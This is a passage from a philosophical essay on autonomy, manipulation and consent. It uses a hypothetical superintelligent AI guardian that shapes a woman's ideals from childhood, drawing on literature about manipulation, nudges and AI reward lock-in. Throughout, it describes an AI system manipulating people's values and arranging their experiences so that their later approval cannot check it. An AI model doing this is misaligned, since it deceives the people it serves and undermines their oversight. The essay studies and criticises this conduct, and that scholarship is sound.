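Under Christman's earlier test, whether an ideal is a person's own depends on whether she resisted, or would have resisted, its development. Beth would have resisted her brainwashers because she already valued something else, but a guardian that starts early enough meets no such opposition. A six-year-old whose guardian praises her for waiting her turn has little reason to resist, because she doesn't yet have an ideal of boldness that patience would displace.

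The later test is whether Mara would feel alienated on learning how she came to admire patience. She already knows roughly what happened and doesn't mind, but the guardian trained her, and that may be why. A woman who has learned to admire patience may be slow to reject anything, and one who had learned to admire obedience might consider her training the best part of her life. *The Social Dimension of Autonomy* raises a related objection to a different theory, Axel Honneth's, arguing that a theory based on how people experience their relationships cannot deal with domination that they don't experience as domination.

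Christman could answer that the training distorts Mara's reflection, which his last condition forbids. But every child learns to reflect through some kind of training. We would have to say which kinds distort reflection, and asking whether Mara feels alienated from her training would not tell us.

His demand for a variety of conditions is more helpful. Mara might think about her childhood when she is exhausted, or after a year among sailors who regard patience as an excuse for cowardice. If she would give up the ideal in most of these situations, it is less securely hers than she thinks. This test might expose a careless guardian, but a very capable one could raise her to admire patience in every such situation. Mele calls a value "unsheddable" over some period if the person can neither get rid of it nor greatly weaken it in that time. If patience has become unsheddable for Mara, reflection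 will not turn her against it, whatever she learns about its origin.

Another historical approach is to check whether the influence bypassed the person's capacities. This explains what was wrong with changing Beth in her sleep, when she couldn't consider the new values or argue with them. But in another of Mele's stories, a goddess named Diana creates an embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Diana finishes her work before Ernie has any capacities to bypass. De Marco and Cyr point out that a test for bypassing therefore can't distinguish Ernie from anyone else in a world where the past determines the future.

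Mara's upbringing falls between Beth's night and Ernie's creation. At six, she could ask why waiting her turn was good, and the guardian could give her a real answer or change the subject. She could do much less at two, so a bypassing test may count against some of what the guardian did later but miss its earliest influence.

Cyr argues more generally that nobody controls the character they start with, so if people couldn't be free when acting from a character they didn't control, nobody could ever become free. He discusses a story by Greg Egan in which a man called Mark loses the ability to enjoy anything. Doctors repair Mark's brain with a network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and software lets him set how much he enjoys each kind of thing. He uses it to fall in love with a woman called Julia, then worries that he didn't really choose her. Later he decides that everyone has to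 make a life out of what others have left them.

Mark is right that he didn't need to invent himself from nothing. But unlike the 4,000 men, who had no plans for Mark, Mara's guardian had plans for her. It also worked the controls for much of her childhood, whereas Mark worked them himself.

### From Walden Two to an ordinary childhood

McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* quotes a passage in which Robert Kane distinguishes two kinds of control. Constraining control makes people act against their will, while covert nonconstraining control gets them to want what the controller wants, so that they feel they have made up their own minds. Kane's example is the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, which is much like Mara's society. Its founder, Frazier, says that members can do whatever they want, but that they have been conditioned since childhood to want only what they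 can have. Nobody coerces or punishes them, and Frazier calls the community "the freest place on earth".

The members of Walden Two are wholehearted, so Frankfurt's account gives Frazier no reason to doubt that they are free. Kane thinks they lack a deeper freedom, because they did not originally create their own purposes. Mara wants to be more patient than she is and suffers for it, but this may not leave her better off than they are, because the guardian planned her struggle too. Her approval of it may be as much the guardian's work as the members' contentment is Frazier's.

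Kane believes that this deeper freedom is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. But adding chance does not undo manipulation. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman called Paru, whom manipulators turn into a killer overnight. When she wakes, she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or pass out, and nothing yet determines which. Few people would blame her more because the outcome was left open. Similarly, if Mara's guardian had made her patient but left to chance whether she became a clockmaker or a gardener, her patience would still have been the guardian's choice.

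Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that nobody is free if determinism is true. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum murders Ms. White out of self-interest. He responds sensibly to reasons, acts in character and endorses the desire he acts on. Only the cause of his egoism changes, and each version has a counterpart in Mara's life:

| Case | Why Plum is egoistic | A similar history for Mara |
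|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists produce his thoughts moment by moment | The guardian produces each of her patient thoughts |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him when they created him | The guardian designed her to grow up patient |
| 3 | His home and community trained him before he could resist | The guardian chose her stories and teachers |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world | She grew up without a guardian |

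Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no case differs relevantly from the next, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Some critics object that the Plum of Case 1 is hardly an agent. In a later version, the neuroscientists only press a button before Plum starts to reason.

McKenna also accepts that the cases don't differ in any relevant way, but he works through them in the opposite order. In Case 4, Plum can feel remorse, resentment and gratitude, and he had a normal moral education, so an open-minded person should not assume that he is unfree. If the cases are alike, the same is true of Case 1. McKenna concludes only that the manipulated Plum isn't clearly unfree, and does not claim to have shown that he is free.

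Pereboom replies that an undecided person should let the clear cases of manipulation settle the unclear case of determinism. McKenna grants that these cases count for something, but he thinks real life provides evidence on the other side. Religious conversion or the birth of a child can change people's values in ways they neither chose nor foresaw, and we still hold them responsible. He describes a woman whose parent died slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life should not be wasted and regards her childhood as a source of her freedom.

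Pereboom and McKenna disagree about freedom but agree that an ordinary upbringing makes a person no freer than a manipulated one. Mara's guardian could quote either in its defence.

### Looking for a difference

Other philosophers think that the manipulated person differs from the rest of us, and some attribute the difference to the manipulator. Cyr mentions Robyn Repko Waller's view that Diana's intentions set Ernie apart from people whose lives nobody designed. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that a form of freedom called social autonomy explains what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and the more fanciful cases. Such views might distinguish Mara from someone whose childhood nobody planned, but they would also have to deal with parents who instil values on purpose.

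De Marco and Cyr give a case that challenges the focus on manipulators. Natalie is a kind woman until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and leaves her with a killer's values. If we think she is not responsible for what she does next, it can't be because somebody planned it.

The difference might instead be that manipulation harms people's psychological capacities. According to Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, many philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism believe this harm is why we judge manipulated people unfree. That would favour Mara's guardian, whose trials have probably improved her self-control.

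McKenna doubts that any such difference will hold up for long, because an opponent can usually redesign the case so that the manipulated person meets whatever condition a philosopher adds. In earlier work, he suggested that people manipulated in midlife are fully responsible for what they do afterwards but not for the characters they act from, so they are responsible for fewer things. On a similar view of her childhood, Mara would deserve credit for holding back what she wanted to say this morning, but less for being the sort of person who tries to.

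Even if McKenna is completely right, Mara's endorsement still cannot serve as a check on the guardian. A student might adopt her teacher's politics, think them over for twenty years and keep them. They would then be as much hers as anyone's politics are, and it would be insulting to treat her vote as the teacher's. But if the teacher would have produced an equally thoughtful supporter of whatever he taught, he could not cite her agreement as evidence that his politics were right. Mara's ideal can be her own in the same way, and if it is, her friends have good reason to respect her decision to continue the trial.

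### When influence is manipulative

The stories about Beth and Plum involve drastic methods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls global manipulation. It distinguishes these from ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips, nagging and making people doubt their own judgement. The distinction is harder to maintain for a guardian, because one that used ordinary methods skilfully for thirty years could change a person as much as brainwashing would.

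*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert, or hidden, in this sense if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Mara knows about her present trials, so they are not hidden. The guardian's choice of stories was hidden when she was six, and it had already had most of its effect by the time she found out.

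The encyclopedia objects that much manipulation is obvious. People who nag or sulk usually want their victims to notice. If the guardian had gone coldly silent whenever Mara rushed, she would have known what it was doing, and it would still have been manipulating her. A defender of the definition could say that only the intention has to be hidden, but the intention behind sulking is often plain too.

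Robert Noggle's rival account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it, a manipulator tries to get people to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. On this view, a guardian that led Mara to admire patience would be manipulating her if it thought patience overrated and encouraged it only because patient people complain less, but not if it sincerely thought patience admirable. The definition may be right, but Mara's childhood could be the same in both cases, so she could apply it only if she already knew what her guardian thought.

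It also seems to exclude unintended shaping, because tricking someone requires intent. Yet systems can shape people without anyone intending it. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) cites black Netflix users who reported in 2018 that the service seemed to be choosing films for them by race, and describes this as an unintended effect of a system that used whatever patterns kept people watching. A guardian that raised Mara's ratings of her life might likewise change her ideals unintentionally.

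Some philosophers have proposed that manipulation is careless influence, whether or not it is hidden. This account fits a superintelligent guardian better than one that requires hidden influence, because the guardian would usually foresee how its choices affected people's ideals. It could not then excuse carelessness about those effects by claiming to have been distracted.

An AI guardian also couldn't excuse deliberate steering by pointing out that some influence is unavoidable. The encyclopedia imagines a man on a packed underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. If he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, the crowding doesn't excuse him.

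### Authenticity with a very good recommender

Brown mainly discusses how recommendation algorithms affect authenticity, or being one's true self. In Brown's account, authenticity includes acting on the desires one endorses, as Frankfurt described, and understanding oneself.

Current algorithms do badly on the first part because they learn mostly from behaviour. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or stopped scrolling to talk to his wife. Brown proposes systems that ask people what they want to see and explain their recommendations. Mara's guardian already asks about her ideal, fits her trials to it and tells her roughly why it chose them, so it is an excellent recommender by these standards.

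A personalized feed can help people understand themselves or mislead them. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man long married to a woman, who notices that his feed is full of posts for LGBTQ+ people and begins to think about a side of himself he had neglected. Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one and sees less of her family. But the algorithm may have chosen the posts because of where she lives. Unless she is told why she was shown them, she could be trying to suppress a trait she doesn't have.

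Mara could make a mistake like Farah's. After years of dealing with slow apprentices and late gears, she may conclude that she has always been patient at heart. If she asks, the guardian can truthfully say that it chose these trials because she admires patience. But to understand herself, she would also need to know why she admires it and what else she might have admired.

Yet Brown thinks a desire can be authentic even if someone else prompted it. A lawyer may not discover that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. By this standard, Mara's ideal could be authentic even though the guardian prompted it. Brown also sees a danger in giving people only what they ask for. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual partly through recommendations she would probably never have requested. If every trial serves the ideal Mara already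 reports, she will have fewer chances to find out that she would rather be a different kind of person.

### Deciding for oneself in a superintelligent world

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an online post, argues that people could still determine their own lives under a superintelligence. Our actions are ours even though the laws of physics carry them out. In the same way, a superintelligence could predict Mara's actions, or even carry them out for her, and they would still be hers as long as she kept her own influence on them. The danger is that it might change her so much that her decisions were no longer her own.

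To guard against this, the post considers all the lives a person might have led, under every possible influence. Although each life depends on what happens in it, the whole collection depends only on the person. The post then excludes lives in which something rewrites her mind. The remaining lives might contain no superintelligence, or only mild, unintrusive improvements in her ability to think. Her decisions in these lives, taken together, show what she would legitimately decide. Those decisions should also mostly settle which lives count and how to combine them.

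A commenter objects that people may come to defer to the AI and never develop skills such as controlling their urges. The post's author replies that the argument is about whether human decisions become unnecessary, and that a superintelligence can't make these decisions for people because too much help would make the decisions no longer their own. Mara's guardian gives her plenty of practice in self-control, but the commenter's worry could still apply to her ability to choose an ideal.

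The proposal goes further than Frankfurt's or Christman's, because the guardian can't win the approval of a Mara it never met. But the result depends heavily on when the imagined lives begin. If they begin when she is forty, they all start with the patience her guardian taught her. If they begin at birth, some Maras will repair clocks and others will go to sea, and they may disagree about which lives should count. In practice, the guardian would probably also have to work out how these lives would go, so Mara would have to take its word for what she would have wanted without it.

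## Does later approval justify a trial that helped to produce it?

A guardian could skip the imagined lives, set Mara a trial and ask her about it afterwards. It would then be relying on later endorsement, which is the approval a person gives after a trial has changed her. People defend strict teachers and army sergeants in the same way, and those they trained sometimes agree.

Suppose Mara is impatient at twenty and rather proud of it. Without asking her, the guardian lets snow close the road while she is staying in a mountain hut, where there is nothing to do all winter except repair a tower clock. She is furious until about February, but by spring she has begun to admire people who can do such work. At forty, having thought about it, she sincerely says she doesn't mind what the guardian did, but she is judging it by an ideal she acquired that winter.

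### Consent that comes afterwards

According to Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin was the first to suggest that consent might justify an interference that had already happened. In 1972, Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child would one day see the wisdom of them. The child's future approval was what mattered, even if he didn't approve at the time.

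Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea beyond parents. She defined paternalism as coercive interference with people mainly for their own welfare, and looked for a necessary and sufficient condition for justifying it, based on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the central part of this condition, which requires that the person explicitly consent beforehand or afterwards, or at least be disposed to consent afterwards if someone asks her or tells her something relevant. Mara's winter meets this part of the condition.

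Van De Veer objected that people keep a right until they give it up. If Mara had a right at twenty not to spend the winter in the hut, it is hard to see how anything she says at forty could have removed it then. He later added that people may die before they can consent, so whether the interference was right would depend on luck. Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what we should think if a grateful person changes her mind again and regrets the interference.

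Chwang answers that these problems also arise for advance consent, which everyone accepts as a justification. A patient can change her mind several times before an operation. And if somebody tampers with the evidence, a surgeon may operate in good faith on a patient who refused. We might excuse the surgeon because she reasonably expected she had consent. But then we should also excuse someone who reasonably expects consent later, even if lightning strikes the person before they can give it. On this reading, the authority to interfere comes from a justified expectation of consent. A guardian would therefore gain more authority over Mara as it got better at predicting her.

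Chwang also separates consent from gratitude, which the critics had conflated. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it, you can be glad of how things turned out and still demand compensation for the bag. For Chwang, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up one's right to complain. The guardian can't treat Mara's gratitude as consent, because she might love the person she has become and still want an apology for the winter.

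Other philosophers deny that interference always needs later consent. In an example from John Stuart Mill, an officer seizes a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, because there is no time to warn him. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if the man condemns the rescue, interfering with him again would be wrong, but the first interference remains justified as long as nobody knew at the time that he would object. An officer with seconds to act can easily meet that condition, but a guardian that foresaw Mara's objections could not.

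Chwang's hardest case is Don Juan, who has sex with women despite their refusal because he has good reason to think they will change their attitude afterwards. Most people would call this rape whatever the women say later. Chwang suspects that we imagine the women as grateful rather than consenting. For readers who are sure that Don Juan acts wrongly, he adds that going ahead is also rape if a woman agreed yesterday and refuses today, so the case counts against advance consent as much as against later consent. He concludes that in sexual matters a refusal can outweigh consent at another time. If someone agrees to sell his Beatles albums and then has second thoughts, those second thoughts need not outweigh his agreement.

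Changing someone's character seems closer to sex than to selling albums. If so, Mara's fury in the hut may outweigh what she says at forty, and the guardian may have wronged her even though she no longer minds.

### Ideals formed from nothing

Chwang comes closest to the guardian's problem when he imagines a mad scientist who interferes with people and then brainwashes them into consenting to it. He first treats the victims as people who have changed their minds. We already need a rule for deciding which of a person's opinions counts, since someone might say no while sober and yes the next day while drunk. He thinks any acceptable rule will give more weight to the opinion people held before the brainwashing.

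Chwang does not claim to know the full rule. In one of his examples, a creature that has been confused all its life usually likes to wear its red hat. During its only five lucid minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody ever let it wear the hat again. He isn't sure whether we should obey. Mara's case is difficult too. At forty she is calmer and knows more than she did at twenty, which favours her later opinion. But if the winter wore her down instead of teaching her something, her earlier opinion should count for more, and she may not be able to tell which happened.

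A rule of this kind can't help the original Mara, whose guardian encouraged her to admire patience from the age of six, because she had no earlier opinion for the rule to favour. Chwang recognises the difficulty. Children raised in a cult grow into its values without having a chance to refuse them, and so do children of ordinary parents. He answers that only some causes of consent are legitimate. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses people's rational faculties, whereas the man at the bridge still uses his when deciding whether he minds. Chwang leaves the rest of the distinction "nebulous", and theories of manipulation have not settled it either.

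The man at the bridge presumably wanted to go on living before the officer seized him, so the officer, unlike Mara's guardian, did not supply the standard by which the man judges the interference.

### What parents can expect their children to think

The philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to protect the adult that a child will become. Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg thought children have "rights-in-trust", which others must save for them until they are old enough to use them. For example, a two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but cutting off her legs would already violate her right to do so. Together, Feinberg called these rights the child's right to an open future.

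Millum thinks one argument for this right is circular. Feinberg seems to infer that if nobody may make certain choices for Mara as an adult, nobody may make them for her as a child. But respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and a small child is not yet autonomous. If Amitabh says today that Bailu can borrow his pen, she has permission, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. The pen example also raises a problem for Chwang. If tomorrow's refusal can't cancel today's permission, it is unclear why Mara's permission at forty should cancel her refusal at twenty.

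Feinberg noticed a different circle. Parents are supposed to leave the grown child free to pursue her own interests, but the way they raise her helps to create those interests, so they can't simply consult them in deciding how to raise her. He proposed that parents start from the child's natural tendencies and strengthen those, but most children have several. At three, Mara might have sat for an hour with a broken music box and also climbed every wall in the street. Whichever tendency the guardian encouraged, she would later say that the guardian had brought out her true nature.

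Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a similar puzzle about adults who try to change themselves. If a woman's new values continue her old ones, she is only working out the implications of who she already was, and if they don't, she changes, but not by her own doing. Callard's solution is to understand the woman's present efforts by the values she is trying to acquire. This gives later approval a sensible role when Mara is forty, because she is trying to become more patient and may understand patience better once she succeeds. It does little to justify the winter in the hut, since at twenty she wasn't trying to become patient.

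In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, Clayton (2013) uses the child's later opinion as part of an argument against shaping her. He starts from an ideal of independence, on which people decide for themselves what ends to pursue. Many liberals conclude that a state should not promote a religion, because the state has power over citizens who never chose to live under it. Clayton points out that parents have similar power over their children, and concludes that they should not enrol a child in a religion, atheism or any other controversial way of life.

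One objection is that a small child has no considered convictions for her parents to violate. Clayton replies that she will have some later, and may then reject what her parents did. His argument has three premises:

1. It is morally troubling if a grown child rejects her enrolment in retrospect, and parents have weighty reasons to avoid this.
2. Parents know that their child might reject it.
3. They have adequate ways of raising her that don't involve enrolling her.

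Parents therefore have a strong reason not to enrol her. Clayton supports the second premise with John Rawls's observation that people who think freely about how to live will inevitably disagree. He adds that nobody can predict which ends a particular child will adopt.

A sufficiently capable guardian could predict later approval. If it knows that Mara will endorse her training in patience, the second premise is false in her case, and the argument gives the guardian no reason to hold back. Suppose three in ten children whose parents enrol them in some way of life later reject it. Human parents can't tell which three, so they all take a 30% risk. A guardian could avoid that risk by leaving alone the children who would rebel, which seems considerate. It could also shape every child so thoroughly that none of them rebelled, which is much worse than what the parents did. The first premise supports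 only avoiding later rejection, and both methods do that.

Clayton could reply that retrospective rejection is troubling because the child is complaining that someone else chose her ends, and shaping her until she stops complaining would not remove that wrong. This reply fits his ideal of independence and is probably the best one. But whether the guardian was at fault would then not depend on what Mara thinks at forty, so her approval could not excuse it.

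Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, thinks Clayton forbids too much. On Clayton's view, if two families feed their children the same meat, one for a balanced diet and the other to turn them into meat-eaters, only the second fails to respect the children's autonomy. Clayton compares children to patients in a coma, and says surgeons should let such patients wake up and decide for themselves whether to have a nose job. Hohl answers that children, unlike these patients, take part in forming their own values. They start asking "why" at two or three, and by four or five they may be asking about the nature of God.

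She concludes that parents may try to convince their children of their own views, as long as they don't try to control what the children end up believing. They should encourage questions, tell the truth and respect other views. They must not punish disagreement or make a child profess agreement. Because parents have so much power, they must also make sure that other adults influence the child from an early age, without controlling these adults or picking only those who agree with them. An atheist parent, for example, should let a Christian friend argue for Christianity.

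These conditions partly provide the account of legitimate causes that Chwang left open, and none of them refers to what the child will later think. Mara's guardian could answer her questions honestly and never punish her for impatience, but it would have trouble giving up control. When parents invite an outspoken friend to dinner, they don't know what their child will think of him. A guardian that knew exactly what Mara would think of every possible guest could invite dozens without giving up any control. Hohl distinguishes influence from control by what parents intend, whatever effects they expect. That is a reasonable way to judge people who are guessing at the effects, but it is hard to apply to a guardian that knows the result of each invitation in advance.

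### Approval that would have come either way

Even if philosophers agreed on which influences are legitimate, the guardian might have several legitimate ways to raise Mara, and she might approve of any of them afterwards. The literature on nudges has a version of this problem. Thaler and Sunstein's test is that nudges should leave people better off by their own judgment. Sunstein (2017) defends this test against Sugden's criticisms in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, where he sorts the cases into three categories.

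The test works well for people who want to change before the nudge and are glad of it afterwards. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but tends to forget, so he is glad when his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wishes he could stop smoking but lacks the self-control, and he finally stops when his government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Sunstein thinks self-control problems like Ted's are common, since 70% of the roughly 200 people he asked online said they had some problem with self-control.

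In the remaining category, the nudge creates or alters the preference, or people would be content with more than one outcome. For example, a woman's health insurance defaults to a cheap plan called Bronze, which she likes and has no interest in switching. If it had defaulted to the more generous and expensive Gold, she would have preferred Gold. A sick man called Thomas can't decide whether to have a risky operation. He takes his doctor's advice to have it, but would just as readily have taken the opposite advice.

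Sunstein accepts that the test gives no way to choose between the two worlds in these cases. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or finding out what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. He still thinks the test is useful, because it rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards. But he admits this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls that the hero of George Orwell's *1984* ends up loving Big Brother.

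Which case Mara resembles depends on how far back we look. At forty she is like Ted. She wants to be patient, snaps at her apprentice anyway, and welcomes a trial that helps her stop. At six she was more like the woman with the health plan, because she had no settled preference between patience and boldness until the guardian encouraged one. If the guardian considered only the past few years, it could classify almost every trial as one where Sunstein's test works well.

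Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has the same gap when a decision involves a transformative experience. It has no unique answer, because people might be happy with their choices either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes such an experience as one that teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes central things about her, such as her core preferences or life goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both.

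This doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. Suppose there is no guardian, and Mara, at nineteen, can join either a clockmaker's workshop or a ship's crew. Nobody advises her, and she decides by tossing a coin. She would become patient in the workshop or bold at sea.

| | Patient Mara | Bold Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Life in the workshop | Approves | Disapproves |
| Life at sea | Disapproves | Approves |

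Depending on the coin, Mara either goes to the workshop, becomes patient and approves of that life, or goes to sea, becomes bold and approves of that one. Asking her to compare the two lives doesn't help, because each Mara thinks the other life would have been worse. Nobody manipulated her, and both Maras may be thinking clearly. If a guardian replaces the coin, it can choose either life and truthfully report that she approves.

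Later approval settles some choices. If the bold Mara would come home at forty wishing she had never left, the guardian has a reason to prefer the workshop. But the more skilfully a guardian can shape people, the fewer lives this test rules out. Suppose Mara could lead any of ten lives. A clumsy guardian might be able to make her approve of the life she led in only two of them, while a superintelligent one might manage it in nine, including a life of obedience. The test would then restrict the superintelligent guardian less, even though that guardian could do more harm.

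If Mara would be glad of either life, and the two are about equally good, it seems not to matter which one the guardian chooses. But her gladness is poor evidence that they are equally good. In one of them she might lose her health and most of her friends, and she might be just as glad of that life if she had learned to care little about health or friends.

In earlier work, Paul suggested that people facing a transformative choice can ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become. The guardian could ask Mara this before an expedition across the ice. She would then be answering before the expedition had changed her, although her answer might still reflect her upbringing. She could hardly have answered it at six. Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare might settle questions that approval cannot, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be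 compared.

### Treating preferences as a range

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) tries to keep a role for people's preferences even when a policy changes them. It concerns interventions on the scale of climate policy, which may change both what economists want to measure and the preferences they use to measure it.

For small interventions, we can often choose between someone's conflicting preferences by checking which fits better with his other attitudes. For example, Simon always takes cake in the cafeteria, but when he is training for a marathon he regrets it and says he prefers fruit. His regret and his hope of running well both fit better with the preference for fruit.

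This is harder when the intervention is large. People in Ljubljana protested when the city announced a plan to ban cars from its centre, but approved of the ban once it was in place. They may have learned that their fears were unfounded. But such a large intervention might also have changed how much they valued being outdoors or getting to work quickly, which would leave no fixed attitudes to check their approval against. A guardian that has been with Mara since childhood may have influenced nearly all her attitudes, so we could expect them to fit together whichever way it raised her.

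The article's remedy is to treat preferences that vary with circumstances as a single imprecise preference covering a range, rather than look for one true preference, provided we have no good reason to dismiss any of them. Suppose Simon would sell a football ticket for €20 when thinking about his career and for €30 when thinking about the match. He would want €100 if he mistook the standing-room ticket for a seated one. We ignore the €100 because it rests on a mistake, and conclude that using the ticket is worth between €20 and €30 to him. Getting him one for €10 would therefore be good for him.

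Some ranges are less helpful. An energy-saving appliance offers an even chance of gaining €1,500 or losing €1,000. To someone who weighs gains and losses equally, it is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = €250. To someone who counts losses double, it is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 = −€250. If the same person does one or the other depending on the circumstances, the value ranges from −€250 to €250, and we can't tell from this range whether the government should make such appliances compulsory.

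At this point the article brings in other evidence, such as a randomised trial that measures people's welfare without relying on their preferences. It can do so because it treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and denies that something is good for them because it satisfies a preference. But to guard against paternalism, the article lets the other evidence decide only within the range. If people would not choose a policy under any circumstances, the government should not impose it on them, even if it would do them good.

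The remedy gives a sensible answer for Mara's two lives. Suppose patient Mara values the workshop 6 points above the sea, bold Mara values the sea 6 points above the workshop, and neither is mistaken. The value of going to sea instead of to the workshop then ranges from −6 to 6, so her preferences permit either life, and the guardian needs other evidence about which is better for her. It can't simply ask how happy she is, because institutions may shape people's aspirations as well as their circumstances, as *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) warns.

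The guardrail works less well here, because a guardian can change what it rules out. Suppose the guardian considers making Mara carry stones up and down a hill for a year, to no purpose. Patient Mara and bold Mara would both value this at −5, so the guardian may not do it. But it could also have raised an obedient Mara, who would value the same year at 5 because the guardian had asked for it. If we include her, the range runs from −5 to 5, and the guardian may go ahead if it finds other evidence in favour. The obedient Mara is not mistaken about the stones, so we can't ignore her for the reason we ignored the €100. The article allows us to exclude circumstances on other good grounds, but to exclude hers we would have to explain what was wrong with the way she came to value obedience. Governments face less of this problem, because they can't raise citizens to have whatever values they choose.

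Approval is evidence of a good upbringing to the extent that it is more likely after a good upbringing than after a bad one. Suppose 80% of people who were raised well approve of their upbringing, and so do 40% of those who were raised badly. If we start out thinking that someone's upbringing was equally likely to be good or bad, her approval raises the probability that it was good from 50% to 67%.

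Now suppose a guardian is so skilful that 99% of the people it raises well approve, and so do 90% of those it raises badly. Approval then raises the probability that the upbringing was good only from 50% to about 52%. Disapproval lowers it to about 9%, because it is ten times as likely after a bad upbringing as after a good one. These figures are invented, but they suggest that such a guardian would learn more from one serious complaint than from years of approval. If it could win approval from 99% of people however it raised them, neither approval nor complaints would help it judge whether it had raised them well.

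## Can a person's earlier or uninfluenced ideals serve as the standard?

A guardian that can win almost anyone's approval might do better to consult a version of the person that it has not shaped. It could ask Mara before a trial instead of afterwards, or work out what she would have admired if it had left her alone. It could also limit itself to trials that every person she might become would accept. Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, which include versions of all these ideas.

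### Judging by the earlier self

The initial-reward rule scores every step by the person's initial state of mind, which is why it kept Mara in the mountain hut. The guardian can't raise its score by changing her ideal, which removes one strong incentive to do so.

People sometimes want others to hold them to their present ideals. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age, he asks. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man she married.

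Mara could ask her guardian for a similar promise about patience. But if the guardian had taught her to admire patience, a promise never to let her give it up would bind her to the guardian's choice.

Even if the ideal was entirely hers, the rule gives the guardian a reason to stop her from changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, his AI scores best by continuing to show him videos and converting him again if he recovers. A therapy chatbot might encourage unhealthy thoughts because the user endorsed them at the start, even if he would soon have begun to question them. In the cooking game, a player who cares only about delivering dishes might pick up an onion because it is on her way. Carrying it would make her like carrying onions more, so a robot that scored by her starting preferences would block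 her, even when the onion would help her team.

Suppose Mara meets an explorer at fifty and begins to admire courage. She now wants to go on expeditions instead of to the hut. Patient Mara values an expedition at 2 and a trip to the hut at 6, so a guardian that still uses those values loses 4 points each time Mara chooses an expedition. This gives it a reason to keep explorers out of her town. Asking her again every few years what she admires would not help much, since a Mara who never meets an explorer will probably keep saying patience.

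Old ideals may also fit badly when the world changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns of this for any system that ties people closely to their past preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI makes the problem worse, because its own activity creates situations in which the words for our values no longer mean quite the same thing. For example, before there were guardians, patience mostly meant putting up with delays that nobody had arranged for the benefit of the person waiting. When a guardian arranges them for that purpose, putting up with them is closer to deference. A woman who formed her ideal of patience before there were guardians may never have considered whether she admires such deference.

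### Parfit's poet

A rule that always sides with a person's original ideal can undermine that ideal. Parfit writes that from the age of 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, although he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most of us to find it hard to believe that it does.

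Carroll and colleagues adapt the example and make it harsher. Their Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. If his AI motivates him, he becomes a poet but dislikes the life, which he now values at −10 per step. If the AI is scored by his original ambition, it should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though doing so makes him lose that ambition.

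A guardian could treat Mara the same way. While she admires patience, she may think that ten years of slow, frustrating work would be better for her than five. If by the seventh year she is sick of waiting, and of everyone who praises it, the guardian should still carry on, because under this standard only her earlier judgment counts.

Parfit's own view leaves more room for people to change. He finds it plausible that someone who loses a desire because she has rejected the ideal behind it can rationally ignore the old desire, unless she regards the change as a corruption. Under this view, if Mara comes to think courage is more admirable than patience, she need not keep serving patience out of loyalty to her younger self. But she would use her new ideals, which the trials may have given her, to decide whether the change had corrupted her.

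Research on AI alignment has met the same difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers which preference an AI should follow when someone's moral preferences shift, and concludes that we need to know why they shifted, since some changes reflect authentic moral reasoning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that an AI can cope with people who are only discovering what they wanted all along, but has no fixed target when their values genuinely change.

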